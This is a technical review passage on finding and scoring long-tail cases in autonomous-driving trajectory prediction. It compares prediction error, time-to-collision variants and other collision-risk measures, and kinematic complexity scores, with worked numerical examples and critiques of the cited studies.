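A model may make a 5 m error because it has seen too few similar cases, which more data can fix. More data won't help if the road user made a choice that nothing in the recorded past revealed, or if the record is wrong, for example because the tracking software joined the past of one car in a queue to the future of another.

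The supplement to *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* compares the tail with the head at the start of GALTraj's search. Traffic density barely differs between the two, so the hard cases are not simply the crowded ones. Tail agents tend to move faster and turn more, but many show neither an extreme speed nor an extreme turn. Park and colleagues take this as a sign of "semantic uniqueness", meaning that something about the situation is unusual even though the motion is not. That may be right for some of these agents, but a car pulling away gently from a red light also shows no extreme speed or turn, and its situation is ordinary.

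Faster cars tend to have larger prediction errors partly because the errors are measured in metres. If a model misjudges a car's average speed by 5%, a car moving at 5 m/s ends up 1.5 m from its predicted position after six seconds, and one moving at 20 m/s ends up 6 m away. The relative error is the same in both cases, but the faster car is far more likely to fall in the tail.

Scarce data does not explain the errors in Rao and colleagues' failure cases. In some scenes, another object hides the reason for a sudden stop, and the model continues the car's recent motion at nearly constant speed while the real car brakes hard. In others, a car stops at a signal-controlled intersection with little traffic around it, and the model, which has no information about the signal, predicts that the car will drive on. Rao and colleagues suggest giving the model more information about the scene through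 radio links between vehicles and with traffic lights. Even that would not help in a case Makansi and colleagues describe, where a pedestrian unexpectedly turned back and went left.

Such cases are a problem for any method that trains harder on whatever the model gets wrong. The pedestrian's error stays high however often the model sees the example, so the example never leaves the tail. A tracking mistake is worse because GALTraj keeps tail agents close to their recorded paths, so it would produce several realistic-looking versions of a path that nobody drove. Some of Jiang and colleagues' rarest objects have wrongly drawn boxes, so the risk is real.

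Measuring how much several copies of one predictor disagree is an older idea that can separate some of the causes. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2022) do this in *Long-Tail Prediction Uncertainty Aware Trajectory Planning for Self-driving Vehicles*, much as Jiang and colleagues did with their five detectors. The spread among the copies' forecasts estimates how much missing data affects the model, and it can be computed without the true future trajectory.

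This spread and the prediction error are more informative together than either is alone. If the copies disagree and the error is large, more data of that kind would probably help. At the red light, ten well-trained copies should all forecast that the car may stay or go, so their errors can be large even though they agree. A faulty track should also produce a large error and little disagreement, because the copies receive an ordinary past and forecast the same ordinary future. This separation is imperfect. Copies that share a design and a dataset can all be wrong in the same way, and Jiang and colleagues' detectors disagreed about objects that were merely hard to see as well as about rare ones.

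Zhou and colleagues used the copies for planning while driving, which a prediction-error score cannot support. The score requires the end point of a path that the road user has not yet taken. A car can compute it six seconds late and mark the recording for later study, but by then the score is no use as a warning. Their planner generates a set of candidate paths for the car and gives each a cost for jerk, travel time and distance from the lane centre. The cost becomes infinite if the path collides with a predicted one. An ordinary planner uses one predictor and takes the cheapest path. Theirs computes each candidate's cost under every copy, keeps the highest, and picks the path for which this worst case is cheapest:

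chosen path = the T that minimises max over i of cost(T, prediction of copy i)

This is the ordinary planner when it uses one copy, and with ten copies it ran ten times a second on the hardware tested. The reported plans were safer where data were scarce and not excessively cautious where data were plentiful. The evidence comes from one situation in a driving simulator, an unprotected left turn across traffic that ignored the lights, so it is a demonstration rather than a general result.

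### Metres of error are not danger

Even a perfectly reliable error score would not measure how much an error matters for safety. Suppose a car 120 m ahead pulls away from the automated vehicle, and the model places it 2 m too far along its lane. No sensible plan depends on those 2 m. Suppose also that a car in the next lane drifts towards the automated vehicle. Both are 1.8 m wide, so they touch if their centre lines come closer than 1.8 m. The model predicts that the drift will stop with the centre lines 2.0 m apart, which leaves a gap of 20 cm. The car actually drifts to 1.5 m, an error of 0.5 m, and the two collide unless one of them reacts. A ranking by error puts the distant car well above the drifting car, and a cut-off of 1 m would keep only the harmless case.

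The direction of an error also matters. Suppose a model predicts that a pedestrian will stop 1 m short of the kerb, but she steps 1 m into the road. The error in metres would be the same if the model predicted the step into the road and she stopped on the pavement, but the first mistake can kill her, while the second makes the car brake unnecessarily.

*Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2026) tests how prediction error relates to driving performance. A planner drove a simulated car through 9,059 nuScenes scenarios in closed loop, meaning that the car's moves affected what it met next. For each surrounding road user, the planner received six predicted paths from one of three predictors (MTR, AutoBot or Wayformer) that the team had trained on Waymo's data. The team scored the driving in each scenario by collisions, jerk and travel time, and the prediction by six versions of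 ADE and FDE.

They then computed the correlation between forecast accuracy and driving performance, negating the errors so that a higher number always means a better forecast. The correlation was negative for every error measure and every predictor, between −0.34 and −0.42, so the planner tended to drive better in scenarios where the forecasts were less accurate.

Each correlation is calculated across scenarios with one predictor, so it compares kinds of traffic and does not show that worse forecasts improve driving. Open, fast roads probably explain much of the result, since a small misjudgement of speed there leads to an error of many metres while the driving itself is smooth. In slow, dense traffic, vehicles do not move far, so the errors are small, but the planner has to brake and wait. The result is still a direct objection to finding important scenarios by prediction error, because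 the planner did not do worst in the scenarios with the largest errors. Prediction error also had almost no correlation with collisions (0.00 to 0.12).

Da and colleagues propose a score that changes with the situation. They argue that on a quiet motorway the planner needs one accurate forecast, while at a busy junction it needs to know every direction a neighbour might take. A small network estimates the probability P that a scenario is critical from the recent motion of the car and its nearest neighbours. The score is then

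P × diversity + (1 − P) × (−ADE)

where diversity measures the area over which the predicted paths spread. This score correlates with overall driving performance at 0.22 for MTR, 0.27 for AutoBot and 0.18 for Wayformer. The sign is now right for all three, which neither ingredient manages alone. Diversity by itself gives −0.59 with two of the predictors and +0.61 with the third.

The improvement is modest. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of the variation in driving performance, and one of 0.18 for about 3%. The correlations with collisions are between −0.11 and −0.16, so better scores are only weakly associated with fewer collisions.

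## How is collision risk computed from recorded motion, and how reliable is time-to-collision?

Prediction error is a poor indicator of danger, so researchers also score each trajectory by how close it came to a collision. They compute this score from only the recorded positions and velocities, without a prediction model.

### From time-to-collision to a risk score

Traffic engineers have used time-to-collision (TTC) since the 1970s. For two cars in the same lane, TTC is the gap between them divided by the speed at which it shrinks, assuming both cars keep their current velocity. If a car at 15 m/s is 20 m behind a car at 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 5 m every second, so the TTC is 20 / 5 = 4 s.

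TTC is awkward to rank by because it is undefined when the gap stays the same or grows. For this reason, *Method for Comparison of Surrogate Safety Measures in Multi-Vehicle Scenarios* (2023), a study of traffic on a Californian motorway, uses inverse TTC (1/TTC), which is zero in those cases. A TTC of 4 s becomes 0.25 per second, and a TTC of 0.5 s becomes 2 per second.

Road users also meet at angles, so Rao and colleagues compute the inverse in two dimensions. Let r be the neighbour's position minus the target's, and w the neighbour's velocity minus the target's. The dot product r·w multiplies the matching coordinates and adds them up. The distance between the two changes at the rate r·w / ‖r‖, which is negative when they approach each other, so the closing speed is −r·w / ‖r‖. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the TTC, ‖r‖² / (−r·w), and the inverse is −r·w / ‖r‖². Negative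 values, which occur when the two move apart, count as zero. The risk score of a trajectory is the largest value over all neighbours j and all moments t:

y_r = max over t, j of [−r·w]₊ / ‖r‖²

The small plus sign means "zero if negative". One bad moment with one neighbour therefore sets the score of the whole trajectory.

### Three worked cases

The table applies the formula to three situations, with x pointing along the target's lane and y to the side.

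| Situation | r (m) | w (m/s) | −r·w | ‖r‖² | Score (per second) | Apparent TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target at 15 m/s, 20 m behind a car at 10 m/s | (20, 0) | (−5, 0) | 100 | 400 | 0.25 | 4 s |
| Target at 30 m/s, 10 m behind a car at 30 m/s | (10, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 100 | 0 | none |
| Target at 10 m/s, oncoming car at 10 m/s in the next lane, at the worst moment | (3.5, 3.5) | (−20, 0) | 70 | 24.5 | 2.9 | 0.35 s |

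The score for the slow approach is reasonable. The driver has four seconds to react and needs to lose only 5 m/s.

The second driver is the motorway tailgater from earlier, who scores zero because both cars are travelling at the same speed. Suppose the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² and the driver behind takes one second to react, then brakes equally hard. The gap shrinks from 10 m to 6 m in that second, the cars then close at a steady 8 m/s, and they collide 1.75 seconds after the leader starts braking. The score would turn positive only after the leader started braking, so it stays at zero if the leader never brakes during the recording.

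In the third case, the two cars pass each other normally in their own lanes, but the score is more than eleven times that of the slow approach. When the oncoming car is x metres ahead, the score is 20x / (x² + 3.5²), which peaks when x equals the sideways distance of 3.5 m. In general, when two road users pass on parallel lines, the score peaks at their relative speed divided by twice the sideways distance between them. A car that passes at 10 m/s with its centre line 1.5 m from a pedestrian on the pavement therefore has a peak score of 3.3.

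The peak is also brief, so the score depends on when positions are recorded. In nuScenes, positions are recorded twice a second, and the oncoming car gets 10 m closer between recordings. The largest recorded value for the same harmless pass can therefore be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.9.

### Points that never collide

One cause of these errors is that the formula treats each vehicle as a point at its centre. Two cars 4.5 m long touch when their centres are still 4.5 m apart. If the driver in the first case never brakes, the score at impact is 5 / 4.5, or 1.1 per second, with an apparent TTC of 0.9 s. A rear-end collision at 5 m/s therefore ranks below two cars that pass safely. *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018) lists this among the general limits of such measures, which commonly track the centre of each vehicle and ignore its dimensions.

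The formula also lacks a test of whether the two are on a collision course. Such a test is easy to add. If both keep their velocities, the centres will pass each other at a distance of

b = |r_x w_y − r_y w_x| / ‖w‖

For the oncoming cars this gives 70 / 20 = 3.5 m. Cars that are 1.8 m wide and travel on parallel lines touch only if b is below 1.8 m, so the correct score is zero. Without this test, a list of the riskiest 5% of trajectories probably contains many ordinary passes on two-lane roads, because SAIL's formula has no term to exclude them.

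A later paper from the same group, *Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (Rao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Its score takes the most threatening neighbour at each moment and then averages over time. Over eight seconds centred on the pass, the oncoming car averages about 0.4 per second instead of peaking at 2.9. But averaging also lowers the scores of real emergencies. A near-miss that scores 2 for one second and zero for the other seven averages only 0.25.

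### Measures that fill the gaps

Computing TTC from the vehicles' outlines avoids treating them as points and checks whether they are on a collision course. The method moves two rectangles forward at their current velocities and records when they first overlap. If they never do, the TTC is infinite. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2024) compute a two-dimensional TTC in a similar way in *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* and have published code for it. With this method, the oncoming cars get an infinite TTC and the rear-end collision gets a TTC of zero at impact, but the tailgater still registers no risk.

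Time headway, the time gap used earlier to subdivide lane keeping, identifies the tailgater because it does not depend on the speed difference and stays low as long as the driver follows too closely. A related measure, the potential index for collision with urgent deceleration, is the distance that would remain between two cars if both braked equally hard to a stop, with the follower starting after a reaction time. With a reaction time of one second, the tailgater's index is 10 − 30 = −20 m, so the gap would have to be at least 20 m longer to avoid a collision.

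Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, turns the same idea into a minimum safe distance. It assumes the worst plausible behaviour. The car in front, at speed v_f, brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. The car behind, at speed v_r, accelerates at a for the whole response time ρ and then brakes at no less than b_min. The safe distance is what the follower travels before stopping minus what the leader travels:

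d_min = [v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)]₊

The first two terms are the distance the follower covers during the response time, the third is its braking distance from its new speed, and the last is the leader's braking distance. For two cars at 30 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the formula gives a minimum safe gap of 30 + 1 + 85.3 − 56.3, or about 60 m. If the follower does not accelerate and brakes as hard as the leader, the minimum is 30 m. If it brakes at only 4 m/s², with the other values from the first example, the minimum is 103 m. The recorded gap of 10 m is too short under all three sets of assumptions, but a gap of 50 m is safe only under the second, so its classification depends on the chosen values.

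RSS defines a similar minimum distance to the side and classifies a situation as dangerous only if both the lengthwise and sideways distances are too short. Oncoming cars are therefore not classified as dangerous as long as each stays in its lane. SAML, which averages inverse TTC over time, includes lengthwise and sideways risk terms that extend RSS.

Crossing paths need a different measure, post-encroachment time, which *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) defines as the time between one road user leaving the crossing zone and the other arriving there. If a car clears the zone at 3.0 s and a cyclist enters it at 4.2 s, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 s. The measure uses recorded motion without extrapolating, but it is undefined if the cyclist stops short of the zone. All these measures can miss danger that an early reaction removes.

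Finally, situations with the same TTC can require very different braking. A car closing at 5 m/s from 20 m and one closing at 20 m/s from 80 m both have a TTC of 4 s, but the first has to brake at 0.6 m/s² to avoid a crash and the second at 2.5 m/s². This required deceleration is the squared closing speed divided by twice the gap.

All these measures need a threshold, and a threshold that suits one setting can be wrong for another. Jiao and colleagues note that a TTC of 3 s may be dangerous between cars travelling fast on a motorway but not between drivers who cooperate in a lane change or slow down for a junction. A post-encroachment time of 2 s may be risky between crossing cars but is not uncommon among cyclists.

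### The risk pyramid

Traffic safety researchers turned to such measures because crashes are too rare to study directly. The event database of the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, in which American drivers drove instrumented cars for a year or more in the early 2000s, holds 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes from about two million miles. That is about one event every 2,400 miles, and eleven near-crashes for each crash. Traffic engineers picture the frequency of events as a pyramid, with undisturbed driving at the base, conflicts and near-misses above it, and injuries and deaths at the top. Because near-misses are more common than crashes, counting them gives results in weeks rather than years.

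Estimating crash risk from near-misses assumes that both arise in the same way and differ only in whether somebody managed to avoid the impact. According to *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation*, some researchers reject this and regard conflicts and crashes as mutually exclusive, while others think that a conflict becomes a crash when nobody takes evasive action. Jiao and colleagues also argue that the pyramid has a different shape for each kind of interaction, because drivers accept smaller gaps in some situations than in others.

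*Simulating the Unseen* (2025), which argues that crash prediction should learn from crashes that did not happen, reports that many events with a TTC below 1.5 s end safely and that researchers have not agreed on a threshold for danger between 1.0 and 2.5 s. Near-miss measures can therefore rank events by severity, but they cannot give the probability of a crash. A ranking is enough to select the top 5% of trajectories as the long tail, but it has to be accurate, which can be tested against recorded crashes.

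### How many crashes does a threshold catch?

Jiao and colleagues ran one such test on the 100-Car data. They reconstructed vehicle paths from radar and accelerometer records and could match 180 events. From these they kept 66 near-crashes that lasted at least 6 s and had no hard braking in the first three seconds. They counted a warning in the three seconds before the closest approach as correct and one in the first three seconds of the event as a false alarm. For each measure they chose the threshold that came closest to catching every near-crash with no false alarms.

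| Measure | Best threshold | Near-crashes caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 4.2 s | 93.9% | 0% |
| Deceleration rate to avoid a crash | 0.45 m/s² | 92.4% | 7.6% |
| Proportion of stopping distance | 0.52 | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Measure learned from German motorway data | 17 | 95.5% | 4.5% |

The learned measure estimates how closely vehicles normally approach each other in a given situation. A value of 17 means that a gap as small as the observed one occurs about once in 17 such interactions.

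TTC caught 62 of the 66 near-crashes with no false alarms, but the test favours it. In 64 of the events, the other vehicle was directly in front or behind, the situation TTC was designed for. Jiao and colleagues also chose the threshold using the same events on which they evaluated TTC. In one of the four misses, a car merged in front of the recording car, whose driver had to brake, but TTC never fell below 10.59 s.

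The "safe" driving consists of only 66 short windows, and no false alarms in 66 windows is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 4%. At that rate, most alarms would be false because near-crashes are so rare. In the invented set of 10,000 trajectories used earlier, which includes 30 near-collisions, a detector that catches 94% of them and raises a false alarm on 4% of the rest would flag 28 real cases and about 400 harmless ones.

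*Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, July 2026) reports a harder test with a less favourable result. It used 180 dangerous sequences from the 100-Car data and 129 safe ones from driving at least 3 s away from any event and free of hard braking. It also used crashes from SHRP2, a much larger American study of the same kind. Recall is the share of dangerous sequences that receive a warning, and precision is the share of warnings that are correct. The table shows the best precision each measure reached with recall of at least 90% or 80%.

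| Measure | 100-Car, 90% recall | 100-Car, 80% recall | SHRP2 crashes, 90% recall | SHRP2 crashes, 80% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional TTC | 65.4% | 99.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Time advantage | 98.1% | 98.7% | 75.6% | 86.9% |
| Emergency index | 97.3% | 99.5% | 70.2% | 92.9% |
| GSSM | 97.2% | 98.9% | 93.7% | 96.4% |
| Li and colleagues' learned score | 99.4% | 99.6% | 93.7% | 96.3% |

Time advantage is a predicted post-encroachment time, and the emergency index measures how hard a driver would have to brake or swerve. *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2026) presents GSSM, a learned measure that rates a gap by how unusually small it is for the speeds and positions involved.

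Of the 309 sequences from the 100-Car study, 58% are dangerous, so a device that always warns would have a precision of 58%. At 80% recall, the precision of time-to-collision (TTC) implies only about one false alarm among the 129 safe sequences. At 90% recall, its precision is 65%, barely better than always warning, which implies false alarms on roughly 86 of the safe sequences.

On the SHRP2 crashes, TTC has zero precision at both recall levels. A loose enough threshold normally warns of everything and so reaches any recall, so the zero probably means that more than a fifth of the crashes never produced a finite TTC before the impact. Drivers who steer or brake into a collision are not on a collision course until late, and small errors in the reconstructed paths could make a collision look like a miss. The other hand-made measures also performed worse on the new data, while GSSM and the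 learned score held up.

Li and colleagues trained their score on comparisons, since nobody can label a moment of driving with its true crash probability. It is easier to say which of two moments is riskier. A moment shortly before an impact is riskier than an earlier one in the same event, a moment from a conflict is riskier than one from calm driving, and any moment becomes riskier if one shortens the gap. A network takes 13 numbers that describe the two vehicles and outputs a risk R, and training adjusts it so that the probability

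P(A riskier than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

is high for pairs in which A really is the riskier moment. On SHRP2 the score is no more precise than GSSM, but it warns much earlier. At thresholds that keep precision at 90% or more, the average warning came up to 5.96 s before the crash, compared with 2.63 s for GSSM and 1.83 s for TTC.

These tests support TTC as a detector of rear-end conflicts but not as a general measure of danger. They also overstate the reliability of SAIL's risk score, because both teams computed TTC from vehicle outlines and neither tested the point formula.

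The choice of measure matters even more when cars move sideways. Jiao and colleagues applied their two best thresholds, 4.2 s for TTC and 17 for the learned measure, to 13,364 lane changes on German motorways. Of the 750 conflicts that at least one measure flagged for a full second, both flagged 67, TTC alone flagged 18, and the learned measure alone flagged 665. Nobody has checked how many of the 665 were dangerous, and the learned measure responds to unusual closeness, which is not always a threat.

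### RI-DiT: risk as an input

Inverse TTC can also be an input to a prediction model, as well as a way to select the trajectories used to evaluate it. *Risk-Informed Diffusion Transformer for Long-Tail Trajectory Prediction in the Crash Scenario* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a predictor called RI-DiT. At each moment, RI-DiT receives the inverse TTC between the target and six neighbours, the nearest ones ahead and behind in three lanes. It also receives the target's past path and the density, flow and speed of the traffic. A diffusion model, the kind of generator that GALTraj also uses, turns these inputs into features, which the system decodes into ten possible futures.

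Their inverse TTC improves on SAIL's by subtracting half the combined length of the two vehicles from the distance between their centres. But like SAIL's, it works along one axis at a time, so when a car overtakes in the neighbouring lane, the lengthwise distance shrinks to zero and the value rises sharply, although the two cars never come near a collision.

The data come from cameras above Interstate 24 near Nashville. Chen and colleagues chose the morning of 21 November 2022, when a rear-end collision caused a jam from 6:14 to 7:43. Most of the trajectories show traffic in the jam, moving at an average of 4 km/h, though the paper describes them as coming from a crash scenario. Such slow traffic is poorly suited to studying danger, because inverse TTC can be high even when a collision would do little damage. A car rolling at 1.1 m/s towards a stationary car 2 m ahead would at worst dent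 a bumper, but its inverse TTC is 0.55 per second, about twice that of a car closing at 5 m/s from 20 m.

Chen and colleagues defined the long tail as the 10% of cases where a simple recurrent network had the largest final errors. RI-DiT reached a minFDE of 2.68 m on this group and 1.52 m over all cases. Without the diffusion module and with a single predicted path, the figures were 2.75 m and 1.59 m, so the gain on the tail is about 3%. Increasing the number of decoder layers from two to four lowered the tail error by 0.43 m, about six times that gain. Chen and colleagues kept two layers because that version had a lower average error.

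The reported average errors cannot be right in metres. The reported minADE on the top 10% is 0.016 m, but a 50-point path that ends 2.68 m from the truth has an average error of at least 2.68 / 50 = 0.054 m, even if the other 49 points are perfect. One of the two measures must be on a different scale.

The experiments also do not test a version of RI-DiT without inverse TTC, so they do not show whether the risk information improved the predictions. RI-DiT is useful for studying the long tail because of its data, which cover one morning on one motorway. Its results therefore cannot be compared with those of predictors tested on nuScenes or Waymo's data.

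### Fusing perceived and physical risk

*Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) replaces TTC altogether. To find dangerous scenarios in large archives for testing automated vehicles, it defines risk as the probability of an event times its severity.

The probability comes from a driver risk field, a map of where a driver is likely to feel threatened. The field is a ridge that starts at the front of the car and gets lower with distance. It widens with distance and steering angle, and it reaches further ahead at higher speed. The "perceived" half of the risk therefore comes from a formula with tuned parameters rather than from drivers' ratings.

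For the severity they give each pair of road users i and j a cost:

C = w_b C_base + w_a ln(1 + ½ M v_j²) + w_r ln(1 + ¼ M ‖v_j − v_i‖²)

The first term keeps the cost above zero when everyone is stationary, the second grows with the energy of the other vehicle, and the third grows with the energy of a collision between the two. M is a mass, and the three weights w are constants. The cost falls with distance from the other vehicle's rectangular outline. The tailgater still gets a substantial score with no closing speed, because the first two terms do not depend on closing speed and the car in front is well inside the risk field.

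Computing this frame by frame for a large archive would be slow. Xiong and colleagues compute it only for the training data, then train a network to predict future risk from the recent past, with trajectory prediction as a second task. They trained it on INTERACTION, which covers merges, junctions and roundabouts in several countries, and tested it on FLUID, which covers busy signal-controlled junctions and includes labels for risky events.

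| Measure | AUC | Average precision | Precision in the top 100 | Precision in the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-encroachment time | 0.501 | 0.601 | 0.67 | 0.584 |
| Deceleration rate to avoid a crash | 0.493 | 0.615 | 0.72 | 0.593 |
| Time headway | 0.676 | 0.777 | 0.98 | 0.732 |
| PODAR, an earlier collision-risk model | 0.726 | 0.785 | 0.89 | 0.768 |
| Fused risk | 0.792 | 0.825 | 0.95 | 0.799 |

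The AUC is the probability that a measure ranks a random dangerous sample above a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance. Two established measures are no better than chance at these junctions. The fused risk does best in every column except the one for dangerous samples among the 100 ranked highest. Time headway does slightly better there, though it takes only a single division to compute.

The test is easier than a search for rare events because about 60% of its samples appear to have been dangerous. This estimate comes from post-encroachment time, which ranks no better than at random and has an average precision of 0.601. A random ranking's average precision is close to the share of dangerous samples. If so, 80% precision in the top 1,000 is a moderate improvement on random selection, and it would be much lower in a dataset of ordinary driving, where perhaps one trajectory in several hundred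 is dangerous.

This comparison does not include TTC, which Xiong and colleagues compare with their own measure only by its distribution and in a single rear-end collision. The median inverse TTC in their data is 0, so TTC gives no ranking for at least half of the scenarios. The median fused risk is 7.41 on its own scale. In the collision, inverse TTC jumps just before the impact, while the fused risk begins to rise about three seconds earlier, but we can't tell from one collision how often that happens. They also did not test the perceived and physical parts of the fused risk separately, so it is unclear whether the driver risk field adds anything to the energy terms.

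## How is the complexity of a manoeuvre measured?

Measures of kinematic complexity use only the car's own path, so they can capture a swerve around a dog that the tracking software never labelled. Time-to-collision cannot be computed in that case because the recording lacks the dog's position. Complexity measures also need no reference model, but the published formulas leave enough unspecified that two teams could rank the same data differently.

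### The largest jerk plus the largest yaw rate

Jerk, in metres per second cubed, is what a passenger feels as a jolt when the driver stamps on the brake. Yaw rate, the speed of turning, is in radians or degrees per second. For SAIL, Rao and colleagues add the two:

y_s = α · max over t of ‖j(t)‖ + β · max over t of |ψ̇(t)|

Here j(t) is the jerk at time t, ψ̇(t) is the yaw rate, and α and β are fixed weights. The maxima cover the whole recorded trajectory, including the future that the model has to predict, so a single abrupt moment can determine the score. For comparison, *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) counts a drive as comfortable only if, among other things, its jerk stays below 8.37 m/s³ and its yaw rate below 0.95 rad/s, or about 54 degrees per second.

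Jerk and yaw rate have different units, so the weights α and β set how much yaw rate counts the same as a given amount of jerk. Rao and colleagues do not give their values. The values matter when comparing, for example, a car that brakes hard in its lane (largest jerk 12 m/s³, largest yaw rate 0.02 rad/s) with a car that turns at a junction (2 m/s³ and 0.5 rad/s).

| Weights | Hard braking | Junction turn |
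|---|---|---|
| Both 1, yaw rate in radians per second | 12.02 | 2.5 |
| Both 1, yaw rate in degrees per second | 13.1 | 30.6 |
| Each quantity divided by its comfort limit | 1.45 | 0.77 |

When a complexity score combines turning and jolts, switching from radians to degrees can reverse the ranking of two manoeuvres. Dividing each quantity by a comfort limit, or by its spread in the dataset, removes this dependence on units, but the choice of divisor is still a judgement about how much a sharp turn should count relative to a jolt.

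### Four kinds of abrupt manoeuvre

For testing, Rao and colleagues sort trajectories into AMD's four groups of sudden manoeuvres and count everything else as normal. SAIL uses the same groups under slightly different names and describes them as categories of the state-complexity score. The score alone cannot produce these groups because it ignores signs, so hard braking and hard acceleration can have the same value. Distinguishing them requires the direction of the acceleration, and distinguishing a lane change from a turn requires the overall change of heading, which is close to zero after a lane change and about 90 degrees after a turn at a junction.

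Neither paper gives the rule or its cut-offs, and *Appendix for AMD*, the supplement, doesn't either. Another team could therefore not rebuild the groups.

The groups separate easy trajectories from hard ones. The table shows prediction errors at six seconds on nuScenes for SAIL and Q-EANet, an earlier predictor.

| Group | Q-EANet, minADE / minFDE | SAIL, minADE / minFDE |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt acceleration | 0.86 / 1.14 m | 0.80 / 1.01 m |
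| Abrupt deceleration | 0.96 / 1.15 m | 0.90 / 1.08 m |
| Abrupt lane change | 1.13 / 1.64 m | 1.10 / 1.41 m |
| High-curvature turn | 0.97 / 1.37 m | 0.94 / 1.28 m |
| Normal | 0.61 / 0.89 m | 0.61 / 0.78 m |
| All | 0.70 / 0.99 m | 0.69 / 0.88 m |

SAIL's figures are probably for the best of the 25 paths its model outputs, because its final error over all cases is 1.99 m with ten paths. Its final error is 81% higher in abrupt lane changes than in normal driving. Q-EANet's is 84% higher, so the gap does not depend on SAIL's design.

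The AMD supplement has the same 48 error figures as SAIL for horizons of three to six seconds, although the two models differ. Over the whole dataset, with five paths, Rao and colleagues report an average error of 1.23 m for AMD and 1.18 m for SAIL. The two tables of identical figures should count as one result.

Part of the gap comes from how the groups are defined. A car that brakes hard four seconds into the forecast belongs to the deceleration group because of motion that the predictor never received. The groups therefore contain cases where future motion differs from past motion, which makes them hard to predict almost by definition.

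The table also allows a rough estimate of how many trajectories are abrupt. SAIL's average error is 0.69 m over all cases, 0.61 m in normal driving and between 0.80 m and 1.10 m in the other groups. If every trajectory belongs to exactly one group, the share of abrupt ones lies between (0.69 − 0.61) / (1.10 − 0.61), or 16%, and (0.69 − 0.61) / (0.80 − 0.61), or 42%. The final errors give nearly the same range. Even allowing for rounding, the abrupt set would hold at least a seventh of the data, far more than a top 5% subset, and it probably includes many ordinary turns at junctions.

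### A wider set of measures

For SAML, the later method that averages collision risk over time, Rao and colleagues split complexity into eight measures. They compute these from the observed history only, so a car could compute them while driving, but a driver who brakes hard just after the present moment still gets a low complexity score. The history is also short. Two seconds of nuScenes data contain five velocities, which give four accelerations and three values of jerk.

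Five of the measures are root mean squares, meaning that one squares a quantity at each moment, averages the squares and takes the root. Velocity volatility is the first:

C_v = √( mean over t of ‖(v(t) − v(t − Δt)) / Δt‖² )

v is the velocity and Δt the time between samples. The fraction is simply the acceleration, so a car that pulls away from a light at a steady 2 m/s² has a volatility of 2, although nothing about its motion is erratic. The other four replace velocity with acceleration (which gives jerk), heading (yaw rate), yaw rate (angular acceleration) and direction of travel. Averaging makes a single bad sample count for less than it does in SAIL's maximum, but it does the same to a single emergency.

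Rao and colleagues include direction of travel to find cases where a vehicle moves in a different direction from the one it faces, as in a skid. But the formula measures how fast the direction of travel changes, so the delivery van that reverses steadily down a dead-end lane scores zero on all five, even though it moves opposite to the way it faces for the whole recording.

Two further measures describe the shape of the path through its curvature, which is one divided by the radius of the circle that fits the path at that moment:

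κ = |v_x a_y − v_y a_x| / (v_x² + v_y²)^(3/2)

The v and a terms are the components of velocity and acceleration. SAML uses the average curvature and the average rate at which it changes. Curvature alone cannot distinguish careful driving from reckless driving, because it does not depend on speed. A turn with a radius of 12 m has a curvature of 0.083 per metre whether the car takes it at 3 m/s or 9 m/s, but the sideways acceleration rises from 0.75 m/s² to 6.75 m/s², which is near the limit of tyre grip on a dry road.

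The last measure is meant to detect irregular speed, such as stop-and-go traffic. It compares the velocity with itself at increasing time lags (the autocovariance) and averages the size of the change from one lag to the next. With so few samples, it mostly reflects the range of speeds covered. A car that brakes steadily through 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 m/s scores 1.5, while one that alternates between 8 and 7 m/s with equally strong accelerations scores only 0.45, although its motion is less regular.

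SAML feeds these eight measures and its risk measures into a small network that outputs a single index. Other teams define complexity differently. *Conditional Flow Matching for Continuous Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives complex trajectories more weight in training by multiplying two factors. The first is the length of the path divided by the straight-line distance between its ends, which is 1 for a straight drive and 1.57 for a semicircular U-turn. The second grows exponentially with a term the paper calls jerk energy, though the printed formula squares the acceleration rather than the jerk. Long steady braking therefore counts as complex, whereas only its start and end would if the formula used jerk.

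### How position errors turn into jerk

Every recorded position is slightly wrong, and each step from position to velocity to acceleration to jerk takes a difference and divides it by the time step. From four positions x₀ to x₃, the jerk is

j ≈ (x₃ − 3x₂ + 3x₁ − x₀) / Δt³

If each position has an independent error of typical size σ, the errors in the numerator combine to σ√(1 + 9 + 9 + 1), or 4.47σ. The table gives the resulting errors in one direction for σ = 0.1 m, without smoothing.

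| Positions per second | Velocity error (m/s) | Acceleration error (m/s²) | Jerk error (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (nuScenes) | 0.28 | 0.98 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 6.1 | 56 |
| 10 (Waymo) | 1.4 | 24 | 447 |
| 24 | 3.4 | 141 | 6,182 |

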